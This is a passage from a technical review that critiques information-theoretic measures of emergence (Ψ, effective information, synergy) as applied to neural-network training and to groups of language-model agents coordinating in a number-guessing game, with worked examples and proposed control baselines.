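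Measuring effective information (EI) would not require samples from actual training runs, because the experimenter sets the weights at random. But a network with random weights has learned nothing, so EI averaged over such weights would mostly describe updates unlike those late in training.

### Two independent weights near a minimum

A simple case shows how Ψ behaves when the weights are the parts. Near its minimum, let the loss be

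L = ½ k w₁² + ½ k w₂²,

where k is the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises on either side. No term contains both weights, so neither affects the other's gradient. The random choice of examples adds independent noise to each gradient, and the update for either weight is

w_t+1 = w_t − η (k w_t + noise) = (1 − ηk) w_t − η × noise.

Each weight keeps a fraction 1 − ηk of its value at each step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, this fraction is 0.9, and the two weights behave exactly like the two unconnected units with an autocorrelation of 0.9. With Gaussian noise and the sum of the weights as V, Ψ is again 0.31 nats, although the weights are independent.

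The value also depends strongly on the learning rate.

| Learning rate, with curvature 1 | Fraction kept per update | Sum predicts itself (nats) | Both weights, added (nats) | Ψ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.96 | 0.67 | 1.29 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 3.11 | 0.69 | 2.42 |

Slower learning therefore looks more emergent. Engineers commonly lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which would raise Ψ even if the loss and the relations between the weights stayed the same. Checkpoint spacing matters just as much. At the lowest learning rate in the table, Ψ is 2.42 nats when the states compared are one update apart and 0.003 nats when they are 1,000 updates apart.

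Full-batch training uses all the examples in every update, so it has no noise. Across runs from random starting points, the sum of the two weights then determines its next value exactly, while each weight still accounts for only half of the sum's variance. Ψ has no upper limit in this case, and any finite value an analyst reports reflects the precision of the estimate.

A learning-rate schedule also changes the transition law during training. If a run spends equal time at learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01, long enough to settle at each, the correct values of Ψ are 0.31 and 1.29 nats respectively. A Gaussian estimator applied to the whole record gives 0.34 nats, because the weights have about ten times as much variance at the higher rate and that half of the record dominates the result.

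Real losses also contain terms that couple the weights. With a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, adding c w₁w₂ to the loss raises Ψ to 0.43 nats if c is 0.5 but lowers it to 0.06 nats if c is −0.5, even though the coupling is equally strong. When c is negative, the weights tend to move together, so each one predicts much of the sum and Ψ subtracts their shared information twice. Stronger springs similarly lowered Ψ in the chain of random walkers that Liardi and colleagues studied.

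A control like the time-shifted baseline for the two unconnected units would pair the first weight from one run with the second weight from another and recalculate their sum. This control gives 0.40 nats for either sign of c, which is what persistence alone would produce. The value of 0.43 is only slightly higher, and 0.06 is much lower. A clear difference from the control in either direction would be evidence that the weights interact.

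### Existing measures with a lag between updates

No published study appears to have calculated Ψ, ΦID or EI with a network's weights as the state and an update as the transition. Pomarico and colleagues come closest. They use transfer entropy, which is the information that the past of one series gives about the next value of another, beyond what the second series' own past gives.

Their classifier has a "mask" for each class, which assigns a number to every input feature. They recorded these numbers after each sweep and calculated the transfer entropy between masks, using 1 to 10 sweeps of history. On the clothing images, the transfer entropy from the sneaker mask to the dress mask was the most distinctive. It was about 1.5 standard deviations above the corresponding value for the satellite data, or 2.8 when they included only the features with the strongest responses. They conclude that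 the sneaker mask drives the learning of the dress mask. The comparison shows a difference between two tasks, but it does not test whether either value exceeds what unrelated masks would produce.

Unrelated masks could produce the same pattern because each one changes abruptly during training. Suppose one binary series switches from 0 to 1 at sweep 10 of 100, and another, for unrelated reasons, switches at sweep 12. With two sweeps of history, the earlier series predicts exactly when the later one will switch. The transfer entropy is about 0.05 bits from the earlier series to the later one and zero in the opposite direction. The order of two events in a single run is therefore enough to create an apparent direction of influence. In the clothing task, the sneaker mask did change a few sweeps before the dress mask. The masks also share every tensor in the chain except one, so they have many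 common causes.

Other studies follow a single number computed from the weights, which could in principle serve as a macro-variable. Jiménez-González and colleagues reduce each training run to one number per epoch, chosen to preserve the distances between the network's states. They find that this number preserves the main features of the dynamics, including the rate at which nearby runs diverge. But they calculate it from each state's distance to every other state in the run, including later ones. The number therefore contains information about the future that the present weights may not contain. This violates supervenience and could by itself make Ψ positive.

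Their method also shows why the lag must be chosen carefully at high learning rates, where small differences between networks grow exponentially. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) reports that this growth lasts for about 30 epochs before levelling off. At longer lags, weights recorded with a small error would barely help predict the exact later weights, even though the update rule is deterministic.

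The norm of the weights, which measures their overall size, is an exact function of the present weights, so it does not have the supervenience problem. Karlov and Kravatskiy use its history to estimate how many dimensions the training dynamics occupy. This estimate fell when they froze most of an image classifier, and the updates became concentrated in fewer directions. It also fell when they removed half the weights of a smaller classifier, although the updates then spread over more directions. In the smaller classifier, tracking the average change in the norm detected such interventions in half the time the estimate took. Any lagged measure of emergence would need to be compared with equally simple statistics.

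*Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (2026) examines whether a few large-scale quantities can predict the later course of training without the individual weights. This kind of predictability is a different property from a positive Ψ. In the example with two independent weights, the sum also keeps 0.9 of its value at each update, and knowing the individual weights doesn't improve the prediction of the sum. A coarse-grained law can therefore be exact and useful even when the parts don't interact.

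### A theorem about causal emergence in training

*Emergence via Phase Transitions* (Truong, 2026) presents a theorem that EI rises when a system passes a critical threshold, and applies it to grokking. In this theory, a system builds higher-level entities from lower-level ones through mechanisms that each require energy. Several mechanisms compete above the threshold and the outcome is partly random, while below it only the mechanism that requires the least energy remains and the outcome is deterministic. In a neural network, the competing mechanisms are a circuit that memorises and one that generalises.

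The theorem depends on six general assumptions and one more. The most important of the six is that the surviving mechanism brings different states closer together, so applying it repeatedly leads to a single fixed point. In this theory, EI is the entropy of the output minus the noise, which is the part of that entropy the input does not explain. Once the mechanism is deterministic, the noise is zero and EI equals the output's entropy.

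The additional assumption, which Truong calls non-degeneracy, requires this output entropy to be at least as large as the mutual information that the competing mechanisms transmitted before the transition. The output entropy is the EI after the transition and the mutual information is the EI before it, so the assumption already states that EI does not fall. Truong includes it because a mechanism that sends every input to the same output would also be deterministic but would have zero EI. That explains why the theorem needs the assumption but does not show that networks satisfy it. Truong first conjectures that it holds for grokking and the other applications, then in the conclusion describes it as satisfied.

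The theorem's stronger conclusion, that EI strictly increases, does not follow. Suppose a system takes two random bits as input. Before the transition, it copies the first bit and replaces the second with a fresh coin flip. The output has 2 bits of entropy, of which 1 bit is noise, so EI is 1 bit. After the transition, it copies the first bit and always sets the second to 0. The noise is gone, but the output has only 1 bit of entropy, so EI is still 1 bit. This example satisfies the non-degeneracy assumption. The proof also compares two different levels of the hierarchy, although Truong defines the assumption by comparing mechanisms at the same level.

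It is also unclear whether the time steps are layers or training steps. Truong defines a network's levels as its layers, starting with the token embeddings, but the transition from many mechanisms to one happens over training. With fixed weights, an ordinary network computes each layer deterministically from the previous one, both before and after grokking. The training updates in Truong's experiments are also deterministic, because they use the full batch. Neither kind of transition therefore contains the noise whose removal is supposed to raise EI.

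The fixed-point argument has a related problem, because it requires a rule that maps a set of states to itself and that the system applies repeatedly. A forward pass applies each layer only once, and the next layer has different weights. Truong argues separately that, for the weights, small deviations from the learned solution are multiplied by 0.999 or 0.998 at each update. For AdamW, this argument sets the gradient term to zero near the solution. That leaves only weight decay, which would shrink all the weights towards zero. The learned solution is stable only if the gradient term balances the weight decay.

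Even if the factor is correct, it describes slow change rather than emergence. For example, two independent noisy weights that keep 0.999 of their value at each update have a Ψ of 2.42 nats. Convergence to a single fixed point would also lower EI at long lags, because at finite precision every starting state eventually leads to the same result.

Truong tested the theory with 111 training runs of small transformers on modular addition. He recorded accuracy, gradient size and weight norm, but reports no values of EI. In the main set of 90 runs, 89 grokked, and the weight norm peaked before grokking in 92% of them, typically about 1,050 steps earlier. The peak could be a useful early sign of grokking, whatever its relation to EI.

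Truong also takes the networks' similar final accuracy, which averages 97.45% with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, as confirmation that they converge to the same solution. But Truong counted a run as grokked only when its test accuracy exceeded 95% at two successive checks. Accuracies spread evenly between 95% and 100% would have a mean of 97.5% and a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the similarity may come largely from this criterion. Accuracy alone also would not confirm the claim, because networks with the same accuracy can have different internal representations.

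## Groups of language-model agents, with rounds as time

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied Ψ and a test for pairwise synergy to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game in rounds. Each round is a time step, and an analyst can rearrange the record of guesses to test whether their order matters.

### The game and the main results

Each of ten agents guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents then learn whether the sum was too high or too low, but not what the others guessed or how many others there are. Agents that all reason alike usually fail. In an example from Riedl's project page (2026), the target is 55. The sum is 50 if every agent guesses 5 and 60 if every agent guesses 6, so a group whose agents all guess the same number swings between the two. The group can reach 55 only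 if some agents guess higher than others.

The round is a natural time step because each agent acts once per round and receives the group's result before acting again. The same ten agents take part in every round, and the sum of their guesses always has the same meaning. However, their latest guesses are not a complete state, because each agent's prompt also lists its earlier guesses and the feedback on them. The transition law may also change from round to round, since an agent that keeps halving its range of candidates makes large changes at first and small ones later.

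Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. Plain groups received the rules and were advised to use binary search, guessing the midpoint of the range left by the feedback. In the persona condition, each agent also had a character with a name, an occupation and a temperament. The third condition added an instruction to think about what others might guess and to complement it. The share of groups that reached the target did not differ significantly between conditions.

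The parts are the agents' guesses, each minus a tenth of the target. The macro-variable V is the group error, which is the sum of the guesses minus the target. Riedl sorted every variable into two bins, high and low, and calculated Ψ at a lag of one round. The pairwise test requires no macro-variable. It measures the synergistic information that two agents' current guesses give about their next guesses taken jointly, and takes the median over all pairs.

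| Test | Plain | Persona | Consider others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ψ above its shuffled baseline, trends removed (p-value) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Pairwise synergy with three bins, trends removed (p-value) | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
| Pairwise synergy with three bins, simulated searchers subtracted (p-value) | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

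The p-values in the first row are for the amount by which Ψ exceeds the median of its shuffled versions, whereas the proof by Rosas and colleagues requires Ψ itself to be positive. Ψ cannot exceed 1 bit with two bins, but one group has a corrected value of 4.88, so its shuffled Ψ must have been below −3.8 bits. This can happen in a short game when chance correlations inflate the ten subtracted terms.

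For Ψ, the evidence from individual groups is weak. Only 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, although combining the p-values with Fisher's method gave a joint p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. When Riedl repeated the experiment with the smaller model Llama 3.1 8B, 3.3% of groups had a p-value below 0.05 and the joint p-value was 1. Fisher's method depends heavily on the smallest p-values. If a group's Ψ is higher than in all 200 shuffles and the analyst records its p-value as zero, that group alone makes the joint p-value zero.

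### What each control rules out

Riedl tested whether it matters which agent made which guess by shuffling the ten guesses among the agents within each round. The shuffle leaves the sum unchanged, so V predicts its own later value as well as before, and only the terms for single agents can change. If the result differs from that of the real record, the agents are not interchangeable. For example, one may tend to guess low throughout the game, but it can do so without taking any account of the others.

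Riedl gives two descriptions of the shuffle meant to break the agents' alignment, and they amount to different tests. In the main text, the shuffle shifts the agents' series in time and preserves each agent's own dynamics. In the appendix, it cuts the game into blocks and reorders them for all agents together. *Cross Mutual Information* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which shuffles the blocks of one series and leaves the other alone. Both series then keep their short-range persistence, and only the relation between them is removed. The appendix's joint shuffle keeps the agents aligned within each round but removes much of the order between rounds, including each agent's own persistence.

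The choice of baseline matters because persistence alone can make Ψ positive, as it did for the two unconnected units. Suppose ten agents ignore the feedback and one another, and each keeps 0.9 of its last deviation and adds fresh noise. With two bins and a long record, Ψ is 0.16 bits. Shuffling all the agents' series together in blocks of two rounds preserves half of the pairs of consecutive rounds and lowers Ψ to 0.03 bits, so subtracting this baseline leaves 0.13 bits of apparent emergence. Shifting each agent's series by a different amount and recalculating the sum keeps Ψ at 0.16 bits, so subtracting that baseline leaves none. In Riedl's data, the median group exceeds its baseline by 0.19 bits, or by 0.07 bits after Riedl removes a straight-line trend from each agent's guesses.

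A longer game would not solve the problem. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) reports that standard tests found a relation between independent but autocorrelated series in over 15% of cases, instead of the intended 5%, and that larger samples did not help. One of Riedl's replications may have added persistence. The reasoning model Qwen3 often got stuck in loops, so Riedl told its agents to repeat their last guess if they were re-evaluating it more than once. Qwen3 gave the strongest results of the four additional models in the pairwise test.

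A joint shuffle in blocks of two rules out strict alternation as the explanation for a difference from the shuffled baseline, because a group that alternates strictly between too high and too low still does so after the shuffle. Looser alternation can still produce a difference.

As a further null model, Riedl simulated agents that carry out binary search mechanically and subtracted their behaviour from the data. This removes the narrowing of the range shared by all searchers. However, the simulated agents are identical and deterministic, so differences in how real agents round their guesses or react to feedback remain.

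The bottom two rows of the table show that which groups have significant synergy depends on the baseline. Removing trends leaves it in all groups except those that considered others, whereas subtracting simulated searchers leaves it only in the groups that considered others. Riedl prefers the latter result because its null model is stricter. But plain groups fell clearly below their baseline (one-sided p = 0.999), so the subtraction may itself distort the measure.

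Game length may also confound the results, because groups stop when they succeed, so unsuccessful groups have more time to develop patterns. Riedl recalculated Ψ using only the early rounds. With the first 15 rounds, the joint result was significant for plain groups and for groups that considered others, and marginal for groups with personas. With the first ten, it was significant only for groups that considered others (p = 0.028). An effect in these rounds cannot come from the extra length of failed games, but ten rounds contain only nine transitions.

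Riedl also used ten-round records to relate the pairwise measures to success. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their interaction did (p = 0.014). With two bins, the pairwise calculation spreads nine transitions over 16 combinations of present and next states, so each group's estimate is very rough.

Finally, Riedl checked the pairwise results with two definitions of redundancy. One is the MMI rule. The other, I_min, comes from Williams and Beer and takes the less informative source separately for each outcome. This check does not exclude persistence, because both definitions make the same mistake with independent sources. For two fair coins that keep their faces, each coin carries 1 bit about the joint future, and both rules count that bit as redundant even though the coins carry different bits. The synergy of a pair is

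Syn = I(both; future) − I(first; future) − I(second; future) + Red,

which gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit of synergy between unrelated coins. Riedl considers MMI conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. The formula implies the opposite, since any excess redundancy adds the same amount of synergy.

### Feedback that every agent receives

None of these controls removes the feedback that drives all ten agents. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared language-model groups with human groups of 2 to 17 players in the same game. In games where the feedback also gave the size of the error, human groups corrected about 77% of the error on average, and model groups about 139%. After an error of +10, the next error would therefore typically be about +2 for a human group and about −4 for a model group.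 The models kept changing their guesses, and agents running the same model sometimes made identical ones. In large groups with numerical feedback, no model agent kept one guess for a whole game, but 19% of human players did, which leaves fewer players to coordinate.

Maini and colleagues also told agents to develop consistent roles and adapt to the group's behaviour, but found no systematic benefit. Identical reactions to a common signal can explain why groups overshoot, but they produce redundancy, which lowers Ψ. Independent variation around a common reaction has a different effect.

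In Riedl's analysis, the macro-variable V is nearly the same as the feedback. If a group guesses too high about as often as too low, sorting its error into two bins recovers the feedback that every agent receives. The game computes V and sends it to all the agents, but no single guess is enough to determine it. V's current value can therefore predict its next value much better than any one guess can, even if no agent considers the others.

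Suppose each of ten agents shifts its guess by 0.3 standard deviations against the latest feedback and adds random noise of its own. The shifts add up while the noise partly cancels, so the group error changes sign in 83% of rounds. With two bins, V carries 0.34 bits about its next value and each agent only 0.025 bits, so

Ψ = 0.34 − 10 × 0.025 = 0.09 bits.

A joint shuffle in blocks of two lowers this to 0.02 bits, leaving 0.07 bits, the same as Riedl's median after removing trends. An effect of this size can therefore arise without roles or reasoning about others, though the match does not prove that Riedl's agents behave the same way.

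The agents' own guesses produce the feedback, so it is not merely an outside cause. The agents interact through it, because one agent's guess can change the message and thereby every other agent's next guess. A replay experiment could separate the effect of this loop from that of a common input by giving each group the recorded feedback from another game. To test whether agents also complement one another, an analyst could model each agent's response to its own history and the feedback, then simulate groups of agents with those responses. If the simulated groups' Ψ matched that of the real groups, complementary roles would not be needed to explain it. Riedl's binary-search agents are a first step towards such a model.

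Riedl acknowledges the role of the feedback and compares it to a mean field in physics, where each particle responds to an average instead of to its neighbours. Groups of three agents carried significant information about the next group error only when the agents were instructed to consider others. In that condition, three agents carried almost no more information than the best pair, and Riedl describes the stable state as informationally redundant.

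Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the prompts caused the differences between conditions. But those differences may not reflect a change in synergy itself. A prompt can change how strongly agents react or how noisy they are, and Liardi and colleagues have shown that synergy and redundancy cannot be compared directly between conditions with different total information.

### Emergence as a process over time

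Riedl and Rosas argue in a position paper that claims of emergence in AI need a test based on information decomposition. In their view, a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They add that emergent properties arise through processes that unfold over time, and are not present in the state at one instant. These conditions would exclude many informal uses of the word, such as calling a team emergent because it outperforms its members.

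Not all of Riedl and Rosas's examples meet the temporal condition. In one, people answer questions first alone and then with an AI system, and improve even on questions that the system cannot solve by itself. Riedl and Rosas argue that neither partner alone can account for the gain, and infer synergy from this. The target is the answer, however, rather than a later state of the pair. They also propose to test whether grokking is a shift from redundancy to synergy by tracking the O-information of a network's hidden units during training. As in the study by Clauw and colleagues, each value would come from a single checkpoint, so it would not measure how well one state predicts a later one.

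For attention heads, they adopt the generation step that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues chose, without arguing for it over layers. Yet they ask analysts to defend the choice of timescale on theoretical grounds. As evidence of robustness, they cite the agreement between heads and experts, and the use of several targets and two redundancy measures in Riedl's game. None of these checks changes what counts as time. The best argument for rounds is that the game's rules determine when agents act and when they learn the result. A comparable argument for tokens would have to show how a head's activity at one step affects later steps.

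The paper's practical guidelines are stricter than its treatment of the evidence. They include shuffled baselines and checks that autocorrelation or shared cues do not explain the synergy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not compare their synergy values with values from shuffled series. The guidelines also include a second redundancy measure "able to disagree with the first", but I_min and MMI agree in the case of the two coins.

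Riedl and Rosas also state that asking agents to consider others shifts groups towards a dominance of synergy. Riedl's main results suggest the opposite, since fewer of these groups had significant pairwise synergy and their evidence from Ψ was the weakest of the three conditions. Only the results from the stricter baseline with three bins and from the earliest rounds support the claim. The prompt's clearest effect was on how well the agents' guesses predicted the next group error.

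### The same controls on layers, tokens and checkpoints

An analyst can reorder recorded rounds or tokens without affecting the game or the text, and many transitions in one record follow roughly the same rule. Running a network's layers in another order, however, produces a different network with different outputs. Reordering only the recorded activations leaves the network unchanged, but it pairs layers that never act on each other directly, so a change in the result may reflect the layers' different weights instead of the loss of order.

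Breaking the alignment between parts is possible on every axis, though the method differs.

| Time axis | Does reordering the record give a useful baseline? | How to break alignment but keep each part's persistence | What may still drive all parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Yes | Shift each agent's guesses by a different amount | Group feedback |
| Generated tokens | Yes | Shift each head's series by a different amount | The text |
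| Layers | No, because each layer has its own law | Take each unit's values at both layers from a different text | The text |
| Checkpoints | Rarely, because it mainly removes the trend of training | Take each weight's values at both checkpoints from a different run | Training data and learning-rate schedule |

For layers, the analyst would take one coordinate's values before and after a layer from one text, and another coordinate's from a second text. This removes only the relation between coordinates, so each coordinate keeps its relation to its own next value, including whatever the residual stream copies. The analyst must then recalculate the macro-variable from the mixed values. A Ψ that differs from this baseline shows that the coordinates are related, but the relation may come from the text they both represent.

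Shuffling identities is harder to transfer to the inside of a network. The ten agents all make the same kind of guess, so the sum is still meaningful after their guesses are exchanged within a round. Attention heads can have very different typical norms, so the effect of exchanging them would reflect those differences as well as any real division of labour. When layers differ in width, units have no identities to preserve from one layer to the next.

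The comparison of early and complete records applies wherever success determines when recording stops. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues avoid this dependence by generating 100 tokens for every prompt. In a study of grokking, stopping each run once the network generalises would produce longer records for slower networks, so the analyst would need to compare all runs over the same number of updates.
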